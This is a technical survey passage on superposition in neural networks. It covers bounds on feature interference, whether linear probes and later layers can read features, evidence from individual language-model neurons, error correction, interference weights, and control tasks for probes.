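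Overlap limits a linear probe less when the task is classification. A probe that labels a text French whenever h is above 0.5 makes exactly the same mistakes as the ReLU readout, because both are wrong only about French questions. The threshold is a nonlinear step that R-squared does not account for.

Thresholds have limits too. Suppose five features have vectors of length 1, evenly spaced around a circle, as in the pentagons that toy models learned, and at most two features are active at once. When features 1 and 3 are active, their sum points along feature 2, so the readout of feature 2 is 0.62 although it is inactive. When features 2 and 4 are active, the readout of feature 2 is only 0.19. No threshold on that readout can therefore separate active from inactive cases, and by symmetry no other readout vector does better. Yet the 16 possible combinations of active features all produce different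 activation vectors, so a lookup table could recover every feature without error.

### How much overlap is unavoidable

If m feature vectors of length 1 share d dimensions, and m is larger than d, their squared overlaps must add up to at least

m(m − d)/d

counting each pair twice. To see why, put all the inner products ⟨aᵢ, aⱼ⟩ into an m-by-m matrix. The diagonal entries are all 1, so the eigenvalues add up to m, and at most d of them are above zero. The squared entries of the matrix add up to the same total as the squared eigenvalues. That total is smallest when the d eigenvalues are equal, which gives d × (m/d)² = m²/d. Subtracting m for the diagonal leaves m(m − d)/d.

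Arrangements that reach this minimum, called tight frames, spread the vectors evenly over all directions. The triangle is a tight frame. Its six ordered pairs each have a squared overlap of 1/4, for a total of 1.5, which matches the minimum given by the formula.

Shi and colleagues calculate the readout error caused by overlap, assuming that the features are uncorrelated, have mean zero and equal variance, and that there is no residual noise. For m features in d dimensions with variance 1, reading each feature with its own vector gives a total squared error of at least m(m − d)/d, while the best linear readout gives at least m − d. A tight frame reaches both minimums, so the error from the feature vectors is m/d times as large. With ten features per dimension, a tight frame gives a squared error per feature of 9 for the feature vectors and 0.9 for the best linear readout, compared with 1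 for always guessing the average.

In a tight frame, the gap from reading a feature with its own vector comes entirely from scale. The best readout vector for feature i is (d/m)aᵢ, which has the same direction as the feature vector but is shorter. Fitting a probe sets the scale automatically, and measures such as AUROC don't depend on it. In less even arrangements, the best readout vector also points in a different direction from the feature vector, as in the French example.

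Even with the right scale, the R-squared is only d/m, which gives the 1/2 found above for two features in one dimension. Real features differ in variance and are often correlated, so the R-squared for a particular feature can be much higher or lower than d/m.

### Readouts that must work on every input

In a layer with 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by about 1/√4,096, or 1/64. Suppose 100 features are active, each with a value of 1. If their overlaps with a readout vector vary randomly in sign, they mostly cancel, and the interference is typically about √100/64, or 0.16, which is small compared with a signal of 1. If all 100 overlaps have this typical size and the same sign, the interference is 100/64, or about 1.6, which is larger than the signal. An adversary who could choose the 100 features from 100,000 would pick those with the largest overlaps and push the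 interference above 5.

Garg and colleagues studied how many dimensions a layer needs for fixed linear readouts to recover all m features to within an error ε, even in the worst case. They assumed that at most k features are active on any input, with values between −1 and 1. They proved that, for a given ε, a width proportional to k² log m is enough. They also proved that, for errors below 1/2 and k small compared with m, the width must be at least proportional to (k²/log k) log(m/k). The required width therefore grows nearly with the square of the number of active features, but only with the logarithm of the total number. For a fixed k, the number of features a layer can hold grows exponentially with its width.

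The proof that k² log m is enough uses random vectors:

1. Give each feature a vector whose entries are +1/√d or −1/√d at random, and use the same vector to read it.
2. The chance that a given pair overlaps by more than μ is at most 2exp(−dμ²/2). There are fewer than m²/2 pairs, so if d is larger than 4 ln(m)/μ², some choice of vectors keeps every overlap below μ.
3. Set μ = ε/k. At most k features interfere with any readout, and each contributes less than ε/k, so the total error stays below ε.

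For 100,000 features in 4,096 dimensions, this argument guarantees an error below 0.5 with up to four active features.

Proving that a layer needs almost this much width is harder because the readout vectors may differ from the feature vectors. The feature vectors can then nearly coincide without spoiling the readouts (see the previous section), so showing that some feature vectors must overlap isn't enough. Garg and colleagues instead study the matrix with entries ⟨bᵢ, aⱼ⟩. Its diagonal entries must be close to 1, and its rank, the number of linearly independent rows, is at most d.

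1. A theorem by the mathematician Noga Alon shows that a large matrix with ones on the diagonal and only small entries elsewhere must have a high rank. If d is too small, every group of m/(4k + 1) features must therefore contain a pair in which one feature interferes with the other's readout by more than ε/k.
2. Draw a graph with a dot for each feature and a line between every such pair. Turán's theorem, a result about how many lines a graph needs if every large group of dots is to contain one, shows that the graph has many lines. Some readout must then have at least 2k large overlaps.
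3. At least k of those overlaps have the same sign. Activating those k features pushes the error above ε, which contradicts the assumption that the readouts work on every input.

Garg and colleagues extended this result to features that are either 0 or 1 and readouts that only have to fall on the correct side of a threshold. The required width still grows almost as fast as k². Adding a constant and a ReLU doesn't help, because a ReLU can't separate two groups of scores that overlap. This is consistent with the example of two features on a line, where the ReLU did well on average but failed on French questions, because a worst-case guarantee has to cover those questions too.

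Other nonlinear methods need far fewer dimensions. Compressed sensing is the study of how to recover a sparse list, one with few nonzero entries, from a small number of measurements. A standard method, basis pursuit, picks the list of feature values with the smallest sum of absolute values among all those that would produce the observed activation vector. With suitable feature vectors, it recovers every list with at most k active features exactly, and the width needs to grow only in proportion to k log(m/k). Feature vectors are suitable, roughly, when no small set of them comes close to cancelling out. The triangle fails this condition because its three vectors add up to zero.

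Basis pursuit solves a new optimisation problem for each input, whereas a linear probe applies the same weights every time. Basis pursuit also requires the feature vectors, which researchers usually don't know for a real network. A result about basis pursuit therefore shows that the information is present, but not that a researcher or the next layer can extract it.

### Readouts that work on most inputs

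The worst case may be rare. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, fixes the set of active features first and then draws the feature vectors at random. Without noise, every linear readout is accurate to within ε with probability at least 1 − δ if

d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2m/δ)

For fixed ε and δ, the width now grows in proportion to k log m. It grows with k instead of k² because random overlaps mostly cancel, so their sum grows with the square root of k. With 100,000 features, 4,096 dimensions, an error of 0.5 and a failure probability of 1%, the formula allows about 30 active features, compared with four in the worst-case construction.

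Both results are correct, and they differ because Garg and colleagues require a single set of vectors to work for every input. A real network also has only one set of vectors, but if those vectors were random and unrelated to which features occur together, Vompa's bound would imply that the readouts fail on a small share of inputs on average. In simulations with up to 4,096 features, 512 dimensions and 24 active features, a slightly sharper approximation was close to the observed failure rate when failures were rare.

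Vompa also separates two kinds of mistake. An inactive feature receives interference from all k active features and may look present, while an active feature receives interference from the other k − 1 and may look absent. Noise adds to the interference, so a layer with less noise can tolerate more interference, and vice versa.

A readout can have a very low R-squared and still be an excellent detector. Suppose each of 100,000 features has a value of 1 on 0.1% of inputs and 0 otherwise, so about 100 are active at once. If their vectors point in random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the best linear R-squared is about 0.04. But the signal is 1 and the typical interference is 0.16, so the AUROC is above 0.9999. R-squared is low because the feature is rare, and the small interference on the many inputs without it adds up to more variation than the signal does. Even so, a detector with a threshold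 of 0.5 would wrongly flag about 0.07% of the inputs that lack the feature, and because the feature is so rare, about four in ten flagged inputs would be false alarms.

The same limits apply to the encoder of a standard sparse autoencoder (SAE), since it consists of linear readouts followed by a simple nonlinear function. Vompa points out that a language model could decode its features more thoroughly by refining its estimates over several layers. It could therefore use features packed too densely for an SAE to read.

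### When correlated features help each other

The calculations so far treat the active features as unrelated, but in real text they occur in predictable combinations. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) showed that interference between such features can improve a readout.

Suppose two features always have the same value, and a layer stores both in one dimension, each with the feature vector 1/√2. The activation is (z₁ + z₂)/√2, and reading either feature with its own vector gives (z₁ + z₂)/2. When both features are 1, the readout is correctly 1, but half of it comes from the feature being read and half is interference from the other feature.

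More generally, if the feature values vary along no more than d independent directions, projecting onto those directions loses no information. The interference in each readout is then proportional to the feature's own value and exactly makes up for a weak signal. Real data meet this condition only approximately, so some harmful interference remains.

Prieto and colleagues tested this on text from Wikipedia. They took the 10,000 most frequent words, leaving out very common ones such as prepositions, and recorded which of them appeared in each block of 20 lines or paragraphs. They then trained the same kind of ReLU model as Elhage and colleagues to compress these lists. With 200 dimensions, the vectors for words with related meanings pointed in similar directions, forming clusters. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions but reappeared when training included weight decay, a penalty on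 large weights.

Weight decay favours projecting onto the d most important directions of variation because this makes the feature vectors shorter overall. Their squared lengths then add up to only d, compared with about m when each of the m features has a vector of length 1 and the model relies on the ReLU to filter out interference.

The names of the months formed a circle in a model with 1,000 dimensions, and seasonal words lay near the months they usually appear with. When "December" appeared in a text, it therefore raised the readout of "Christmas". If all twelve months appeared in the same text, their effects on "Christmas" cancelled. The model also used the ReLU to suppress false readings for absent words.

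The benefit disappears when features that usually occur together appear separately. In the example with two features in one dimension, both readouts are 1/2 when only one feature is present. Vompa gives "Christmas in July" as the kind of unusual combination that a model may need to read correctly. A readout that works well on ordinary text may do badly on such cases, and these errors will barely affect its average score.

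The minimum total squared overlap of the feature vectors doesn't depend on the data, but how much the overlap harms readouts depends on which features occur together. An arrangement with more than the minimum overlap can therefore give better readouts if its overlaps match the correlations in the data.

### Evidence from the neurons of language models

Much of the evidence about superposition in language models comes from individual neurons in the multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block found in most transformer layers. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the residual stream's components, applies a nonlinear function, and adds a fixed vector, multiplied by the result, back to the stream. The residual stream has no natural axes, but the MLP's nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, so it makes sense to ask what each neuron responds to.

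Many neurons seem to be polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated features. Shi and colleagues explain why this isn't sufficient evidence of superposition, although researchers often take it as a sign. If two features have vectors at right angles, rotating both by 45 degrees makes each of two neurons respond to both features. There are still only two features in two dimensions, so a linear readout can separate them perfectly. Training can also leave several features on one neuron even when the layer has room for all of them.

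In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues looked for superposition with sparse probes, which are linear classifiers limited to a few neurons. They tested more than 100 features in seven Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In the early layers, they found neurons that responded to many unrelated phrases. For example, three neurons in one layer each responded to "social security" but also to many other phrases, sometimes more strongly. The sum of their activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens in the data.

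This case is favourable for superposition because only one two-word phrase can end at a given token, so the features almost never interfere by being active together. As the toy models also predict, the early layers combined large input weights with negative constants, which can filter out weak interference.

In the middle layers, Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that seemed to respond to a single feature, such as French text. They ablated one French neuron in each of two models by setting its activation to zero at every token. This raised the loss (the model's prediction error) on French text by an average of 8% in the smallest model, with about 12,000 neurons, and by 0.2% in the largest, with about 524,000. The loss on other kinds of text hardly changed. Both models used their French neuron, but the larger one depended on it far less. Other neurons may have carried the same information,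 though this experiment can't confirm it.

With sparse probes, composition can also look like superposition. If a probe needs several neurons to detect athletes, the feature may be spread over polysemantic neurons, or there may be one neuron for each sport. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that each responded to the names of athletes in a particular sport and, on closer inspection, to the sport in general.

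Several studies from 2026 suggest that neurons mix concepts much less than researchers had thought. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata examined neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, treating each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate halves. Cammarata estimated that about 90% of these halves have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI rated only about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable, even on its most generous measure.

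The 90% is a rough figure from preliminary audits. Cammarata acknowledges that it depends on how many weak activations are included and on what counts as one job. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself". Cammarata regards this as a single job that has branched out, but a stricter judge might count two or three jobs.

Cammarata's results for image networks challenge superposition more directly. In InceptionV1, an older network that had supplied well-known examples of polysemantic neurons, almost none of the last-layer neurons seemed interpretable. After Cammarata retrained it with later improvements to the architecture, but with the same size and training data, 99 to 100% of them seemed interpretable. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable. The smaller ones had neurons for broader categories, such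 as cars in general, whereas superposition would predict neurons that respond to mixtures of unrelated things. This is good evidence that the uninterpretable neurons in InceptionV1 were avoidable, although it comes from one family of image networks and relies on judgements of what a neuron means.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, from an Anthropic research programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied both what activates language model neurons and what those neurons add to the residual stream. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds both to a question about password-cracking software and to one about the author of a Gospel. In both cases it makes the token "John" more likely, because the program is called John the Ripper. Some neurons that look polysemantic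 from their inputs may therefore have a single effect.

Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represent related concepts, so information can be spread across many neurons and still be organized by concept.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons describe a model's computations as sparsely as SAE features do. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested a Qwen model that uses only some of its MLP blocks for each token. Keeping the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in those blocks at each token, and setting the rest to zero, raised the loss by only 2.9%.

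That model may be unusually sparse. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. Explaining a single prediction would therefore involve looking at more neurons in the larger model.

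These findings weaken the case that MLP neurons are too mixed to interpret, but they don't rule out overlap in the residual stream, where researchers often place probes. The largest model that Gurnee and colleagues studied has about 524,000 neurons, all writing to a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions. Even if each neuron represented only one feature, their output vectors could not all be at right angles to one another. We can't tell from the neuron count alone how much harmful interference this causes, because many neurons may write similar information and only some are active at once.

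Single neurons also tend to make worse detectors than fitted probes. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, selected neurons without labelled examples and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled data. A trained classifier can combine many neurons and learn to subtract whatever interferes with the feature.

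## When a readable feature is good enough for the next layer

A probe is accurate if its readings fall on the correct side of a threshold. A network's next layer often has to do more, such as combining two features to detect text that is both French and a question. This can fail even when a probe classifies each feature perfectly, because the result also depends on how far each reading is from its correct value.

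### Three definitions of a linearly represented feature

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel et al., 2024) distinguishes three ways a layer can represent features that are either present or absent.

A feature is linearly separable if some readout vector gives every input with the feature a higher reading than every input without it, however small the difference.

A feature is epsilon-linear if some linear readout, which may include a constant, is within ε of the correct value (0 or 1) on every input. This is the same as being linearly accessible, as defined in the first section. If ε is below 1/2, the feature is also separable.

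A set of features is ReLU-linear if linear readouts followed by a ReLU recover all of them with a small error, averaged over inputs. The error on one input is the square root of the summed squared errors over all the features. This is the definition that suits the toy models of superposition.

ReLU-linear features don't have to be separable. In the earlier example where "French" and "question" share one number, the ReLU readouts have an average error of 0.00014 if each feature is independently present in 1% of texts. But neither feature is separable, because French questions look the same as English statements. A small ε also doesn't ensure a small ReLU error, since errors of 0.1 on each of 10,000 features can add up to a total error of 10.

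A probe with perfect accuracy shows only that the feature is linearly separable on the inputs tested. Accuracy doesn't depend on how far the readings are from the threshold, so a probe that outputs 0.499 when the feature is absent and 0.501 when it is present scores as well as one that outputs 0 and 1.

### Combining two features

Suppose each of two features has a reading between 0 and 0.4 when absent and between 0.45 and 1 when present, and every combination of readings can occur. A threshold of 0.42 detects each feature perfectly. The AND of the two features is true when both are present.

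The readings (0.4, 1) and (1, 0.4) each have one feature absent, so the AND is false for both. The point midway between them is (0.7, 0.7), where both features are present and the AND is true. A weighted sum of the two coordinates has a value at the midpoint equal to the average of its values at the two ends, so if both ends are below a threshold, the midpoint is too. Therefore, no threshold on a weighted sum can separate the true case from the two false ones.

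Epsilon-linear features don't have this problem if the error is small enough. If both readings are within ε of the correct values, their sum is less than 1 + 2ε when at most one feature is present and more than 2 − 2ε when both are. These ranges don't overlap if ε is below 1/4, so a threshold of 3/2 on the sum computes the AND, and a threshold of 1/2 computes the OR.

If all combinations of readings can occur and both features have the same ranges, the AND is separable exactly when the gap between absent and present readings is wider than the range of present readings. For the OR, the gap must be wider than the range of absent readings. In the example, the gap is 0.05 and the ranges are 0.55 and 0.4, so neither is separable. Multiplying the readout vector by a constant doesn't help because it scales the gap and the ranges by the same factor.

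A nonlinear layer can repair the example. For each reading r, two neurons can compute

20 ReLU(r − 0.4) − 20 ReLU(r − 0.45)

which is 0 whenever the feature is absent and 1 whenever it is present. The sum of the two repaired readings then separates the AND. However, the steep slope makes the result fragile, since a disturbance of 0.05 to the original reading can change the output from 0 to 1. The repair also takes two neurons per feature, and a layer in superposition may have fewer neurons than features.

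Hänni and colleagues state the stronger theorem that, for some pairs of separable features, no single MLP layer, however wide, makes the AND or the OR separable. Their proof uses points in a square and counts each feature as present when its coordinate is above zero. That example doesn't work, because the smaller coordinate is above zero exactly when both features are present, and three ReLU neurons can compute it as min(x₁, x₂) = x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

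A small change makes the theorem true. Suppose the first feature is present when x₁ > 0 and the second when x₂ ≥ 0. The AND is then false on the edge where x₁ = 0 and x₂ ≥ 0, and true on the edge where x₂ = 0 and x₁ > 0. Every point on either edge has points arbitrarily close to it where the AND takes the opposite value. An MLP layer's output changes continuously with its input, so any readout that separated the AND would have to equal the threshold on both edges. It would then give the same value to points where the AND is true and points where it is false.

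This argument holds only if inputs can lie arbitrarily close to the thresholds. It never applies to a finite dataset, where there is always some gap and a wide enough layer can separate the AND. But if the gap is narrow, the network needs large weights and extra neurons to widen it, and it becomes more sensitive to noise.

### How errors build up and how a network could remove them

Even epsilon-linear features become less accurate with repeated use. A neuron that computes ReLU(r₁ + r₂ − 1) returns the AND of two features from their readings r₁ and r₂, but if each reading can be wrong by ε, the result can be wrong by almost 2ε. If the initial errors are 0.01, five successive layers of ANDs could increase them to 0.32, which is too large for another AND to be reliable.

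Rounding after each step would prevent this. The function 3 ReLU(r − 1/3) − 3 ReLU(r − 2/3) turns every reading below 1/3 into 0 and every reading above 2/3 into 1, but it again takes two neurons per feature. Hänni and colleagues designed a correction layer in which many features share neurons:

1. Link each feature to a random set of about √(d/k) of the layer's d neurons, where k is the maximum number of active features. Give each link a random sign.
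2. Make each neuron add up the readouts of its linked features, with those signs. Without errors, the total would be a whole number, usually −1, 0 or 1.
3. Round each total to the nearest whole number from −2 to 2, using a function built from several ReLUs. This removes the errors completely if they add up to less than 1/3.
4. Read each feature by averaging over its linked neurons, with the same signs. Other active features affect this reading only through the few neurons they share with it, so the new error is about √(k/d), however large the old error was within the permitted range.

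Each neuron is linked to about m/√(kd) features. Their random signs make the errors partly cancel, so the total error grows only with the square root of the number of linked features. For a fixed k, and ignoring logarithmic factors, the network can repeat the correction indefinitely if it has no more than about d^1.5 features. A network that alternates correction layers with layers of ANDs can carry out a long logical computation correctly on all but a negligible fraction of inputs.

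The theorem applies to very wide layers, and ordinary sizes may be too small for this construction. Suppose a layer has 4,096 dimensions and 10,000 features, with ten active at once. Each readout then has a typical error of about 0.05, and each neuron adds up about 49 readouts. The typical total error is about 0.35, slightly too large for rounding to remove. Shi and colleagues make a similar point about another construction in the same paper. Its width grows with the eighth power of log m, where m is the number of features, and that power is about 25 billion for a million features.

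Language models may correct errors in some other way. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) reports that small changes to a trained model's activations often barely affect its output. The paper finds no such stable regions in models with random weights, and it finds that the regions' boundaries become sharper with more training and in larger models.

Stable regions could have other causes. A more specific prediction of error correction for features in superposition is that the network should suppress changes in arbitrary directions more than changes along feature vectors. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested this on six models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. They rotated activation vectors near the start of the network towards a chosen direction and measured how much rotation it took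 to substantially change activations near the end. They then compared single directions with mixtures of two.

They modelled the response as a sum of the changes along each direction, with each change raised to a power p. At p = 2, a network can be especially sensitive to at most d directions, too few for superposition. Higher values of p remove this limit. For differences of means between matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home", p was about 2.3. The value of p was also above 2 for the decoder directions of a sparse autoencoder, and about 2 for random directions and for the directions in which activations vary most.

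This is evidence that the networks treat some candidate feature vectors differently from other directions, but the effect is modest. If p is 2.3 and two directions are equally sensitive, a change along an equal mixture needs to be only about 5% larger to have the same effect as a change along one of them. The experiment also doesn't identify a mechanism that removes interference between features.

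If a layer corrects errors by rounding small readings to zero, a weak feature could be readable to a probe but have no effect in the network. The probe can amplify a small but consistent signal that the layer would remove.

### Storing features and computing new ones

Reading a new feature from a layer doesn't take much width. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Ball and the Box*, studied layers with random feature vectors, in which k randomly chosen features have the value 1 and the rest have the value 0. They calculated how wide the layer must be for every pairwise AND to be correct on almost all inputs. Using the sum of two readouts and a threshold of 3/2, the width is approximately

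4k(√(2 ln k) + √(2 ln(m − k)))²

With 100,000 features and ten active at once, all five billion ANDs require about 1,900 dimensions. Raising the threshold to about 1.62 reduces this to about 1,300. The higher threshold works better because pairs with one active feature far outnumber pairs with two, so the largest errors tend to come from pairs with one.

Li and colleagues also found that reducing the average number of wrong ANDs to nearly zero can take more width than making every AND correct on almost all inputs. With the same numbers and a threshold of 3/2, getting the average that low takes about 2,200 dimensions. One badly misread feature can make many ANDs wrong at once, so the rare inputs where this happens contribute a large share of the average.

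These calculations cover only the width of the layer being read. Each AND has its own neuron in the next layer, so that layer would need five billion neurons. A deep network with ordinary widths has to pack its results back into a narrow layer before using them again.

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved that, because of this, computing features takes a much larger network than storing them. For a fixed number of active features, storing m features needs a width proportional only to log m (see the previous section), but computing m new ones needs at least on the order of √(m log m) neurons and m log m bits of parameters.

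The proof counts how many different tasks one architecture must be able to perform:

1. A task specifies which pair of input features goes into each of m output ANDs. Even if the pairs are fixed, there are m! ways to assign them to the outputs.
2. The same architecture must perform every one of these tasks, with only its parameters changing. It therefore needs a different parameter setting for each task, which takes at least log₂(m!) bits, or roughly m log₂ m.
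3. A fixed number of layers with d neurons each has a number of weights proportional to d². If each weight has a fixed number of bits, d² must grow at least as fast as m log m.

Ignoring constant factors, a network with 4,096 neurons per layer could therefore compute at most about 1.4 million new features, although it could store far more. The bound still applies if the network gets a fixed share of the relevant inputs wrong, as long as that share is below half.

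Adler and Shavit also constructed a network that nearly reaches this limit, with a number of neurons per layer proportional to √m log m. For inputs that each feed into only a few ANDs, the construction assigns each AND a random set of neurons and sends both of its input features to that set. Each neuron adds the two values and subtracts 1, so its output is positive only if both features are present, apart from noise where sets overlap. Averaging over the set weakens the noise, and thresholding at 1/2 removes it. The results are exact, so errors don't accumulate over repeated steps. Inputs that feed into many ANDs need different techniques.

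The construction covers Boolean functions (those with true-or-false inputs and outputs) and allows two active input features. Allowing k active features multiplies the width by a factor that grows as k2ᵏ log m, which quickly becomes impractical as k increases. The lower bound is weaker if the order of the outputs doesn't matter.

More importantly, the lower bound applies to an architecture that must be able to perform any task in a large family, and a particular function can take far fewer neurons. Hänni and colleagues showed that one layer can make all m(m − 1)/2 pairwise ANDs epsilon-linear with a width that grows roughly as √m, even when the inputs are in superposition. Each neuron responds when at least two features in a random set are active, and averaging the neurons whose sets include both members of a pair gives their AND. Shi and colleagues explain that this doesn't contradict the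 lower bound, because the list of ANDs is fixed and the parameters don't have to specify it. The bound is therefore probably more relevant to arbitrary associations, such as unrelated facts, than to features that follow a common rule.

It is less clear whether training produces such computations. One toy network appeared to compute 100 ReLU functions with only 50 neurons. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (2026) attributes this result to noise in the training targets that mixed different inputs together. Without the mixing, the network did no better than a simple baseline that computed 50 of the functions.

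*Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) revisits the problem with a training objective that penalises large errors more heavily. Shi and colleagues report that the resulting network did share its neurons, with each feature using five to seven of the 50 neurons and each neuron serving 10 to 12 features. But the outputs averaged only about 81% of the correct size, and the network had one layer, so this doesn't show that deep networks learn to correct errors.

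### Interference weights

Superposition affects the connections between layers as well as the activations. Suppose one layer represents feature j with the vector aⱼ, the next layer has a readout vector bᵢ for feature i, and W is the matrix of weights between them. The effective weight from feature j to feature i is

⟨bᵢ, W aⱼ⟩

With m features in each layer, there are m² effective weights, but W has only d² entries. When m is larger than d, the network can't set all the effective weights independently, and some will be nonzero only because features overlap. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025), an informal note from Anthropic, calls these interference weights.

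Their simplest example compresses 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstructs them. Ideally, each feature would affect only its own output. But if the feature vectors have length 1 and also serve as the readout vectors, the bound on overlaps from the previous section implies the unwanted weights have a typical size of at least 0.2, compared with 1 for the wanted ones.

When Olah and colleagues trained this model twice from different random starting points, the wanted weights were clearly positive both times, while the interference weights in one model were unrelated to those in the other. In a more complex model, with 128 features in 16 dimensions, the two kinds overlapped in size, so discarding small weights would not separate them. One could instead compare the weights with those of an uncompressed model, or remove each weight and measure the effect on the loss, but both methods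 take too much computation to apply to every effective weight in a large model.

The note describes its results as very preliminary, but its main idea follows from the algebra and makes a network's weights harder to interpret. A nonzero effective weight from "French" to some later feature doesn't show that training created this connection for a purpose. Interference weights still affect the computation, so changing "French" could slightly change the later feature even if the connection serves no purpose.

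### The probe and the next layer as readers

A probe and the next layer can read the same activations very differently. Researchers fit a probe to one feature on one dataset, so fitting can tilt its readout vector to cancel whatever interferes with that feature. A neuron in the next layer applies the same weights to every input and may have to read many features with them, so the same tilt might make it worse at reading another feature.

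*Learning to Read Out* (2026) compares a fitted probe with a language model's own readout during training. When a model chooses between two answers, such as a singular and a plural verb, its readout vector is the difference between the two words' output vectors. The activations may separate the answers along a different direction, which a probe can learn from labels but the model's readout doesn't yet use.

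The paper also pairs activations from one point in training with output vectors from another. For Pythia-1B, using output vectors from step 1,000 lowered next-word prediction loss by 1.50 nats (natural-log units) for activations from step 256 and by 0.15 nats for activations from step 512. The early activations therefore contained information that the model's own output vectors at those steps weren't using well.

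Normalisation can also make a probe's reading differ from what the next layer receives. In most transformers, each layer rescales the residual stream to a roughly fixed length before reading it. Suppose "French" adds 1 to a readout in two texts, but the activation vector has length 10 in the first and 20 in the second. If normalisation sets both lengths to 10, the signal stays at 1 in the first and falls to 0.5 in the second. A neuron with a threshold of 0.6 would respond only to the first text, while a probe on the original activations would read 1 in both.

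Other features can lengthen the activation vector even if they don't interfere with the readout. Hänni and colleagues note that adding a large vector nearly at right angles to every feature's readout vector has this effect but barely changes the readings. One of their constructions works only if all inputs have about the same length, so they designed a small extra network to equalise the lengths.

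These differences affect how much each measure of readout quality matters:

| Measure | For a probe | For the next layer |
|---|---|---|
| Margin: the gap between absent and present readings | Any gap allows perfect accuracy on the test data, though a wider one is more likely to hold on new data | The gap must be wide compared with the variation within each class if the layer is to combine features by adding their readings |
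| Worst-case error | Rare errors barely affect average accuracy | Rare errors can spread to every later result that depends on the reading |
| Calibration: whether the same reading means the same thing everywhere | Researchers can refit the threshold for each dataset | The same weights and threshold must work in every context |
| Signal size | A tiny signal is enough if the noise along the readout vector is smaller still | Normalisation, other inputs or error correction may make a small signal ineffective |

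Worst-case errors matter more to the network partly because it reads so many features. If each of 10,000 readouts is wrong on 0.1% of inputs, every probe is 99.9% accurate, but an average input has ten wrong readings. Whether these errors do damage depends on what later layers compute from them.

Calibration can fail even when every probe is perfect. Suppose a readout vector gives 0 for non-French text and 1 for French text in news articles, but 2 and 3 in recipes. A probe fitted to either kind of text can be completely accurate on it, but a neuron that uses the same readout vector with a threshold of 0.5 would classify every recipe as French. AUROC calculated separately for each kind of text would be 1 both times and would not reveal the problem.

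Researchers can test whether a simple next layer could use a feature by fitting one probe to the normalised activations, keeping it fixed across different kinds of text, and reporting the full range of readings for each class. This test is stricter than accuracy on one dataset, but a feature can fail it and still be useful to the network, because later layers can combine many neurons, apply several nonlinear steps, and may not need an accurate value for every feature.

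## What a successful probe can owe to chance, labels or the probe itself

A high probe score can come from the probe or its training data rather than from what the network learned. This is easiest to see when the probe has more weights than there are training examples.

### More dimensions than examples

A linear probe on a layer with d dimensions has d weights and a constant. Requiring a particular score for each of n examples gives n equations in d + 1 unknowns. If n is no larger than d + 1, these equations almost always have a solution, even if a coin toss decided every label. A probe that only has to put each score on the correct side of a threshold can fit even more examples. Thomas Cover published a theorem in 1965 showing that a linear probe can separate 2(d + 1) randomly labelled examples half the time.

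Hänni and colleagues cite 2024 experiments by Marks, who co-wrote *The Geometry of Truth*. Marks fitted probes to LLaMA-2-13B, whose activation vectors have 5,120 entries. The data were 1,500 statements such as "The city of Calgary is in Canada" and 1,500 negated ones, with 80% (2,400) used for training. A linear probe on 5,120 entries could fit any labelling of those 2,400 statements, so its training accuracy was uninformative.

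The other 600 statements could provide real evidence. Guessing would get about 50% of them right, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. If a researcher trained a probe on each of 40 layers and all of them were worthless, the best might still reach about 54%. Chance therefore can't explain a held-out accuracy of 90%.

Held-out accuracy can also be too low. Some of Marks's probes scored below 50% on a version of the model with shuffled weights, probably because of how the data were balanced. Suppose five true and five false statements mention India. If all five true statements and three false ones are in the training set, the two in the test set are both false. A probe that has learned to associate India with truth gets both wrong. Keeping related statements together in either the training set or the test set avoids this.

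### Control tasks

A probe can do well on held-out sentences by memorising which label goes with each word. "Walk" is often a verb, so a probe that can identify the word from the activation vector can output the label "verb" that it learned in training, even if the vector contains no information about grammar.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can memorise. They studied ELMo, a language model from 2018, using about 40,000 training sentences in which people had labelled every word with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they assigned each distinct word a random part of speech, so "walk" might be labelled an adverb wherever it appeared. No language model could have learned these labels from text, so a probe can predict them only by identifying each word and memorising its label. They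 defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real labels (%) | Control labels (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, limited to 10 weighted sums | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 neurons | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 neurons | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
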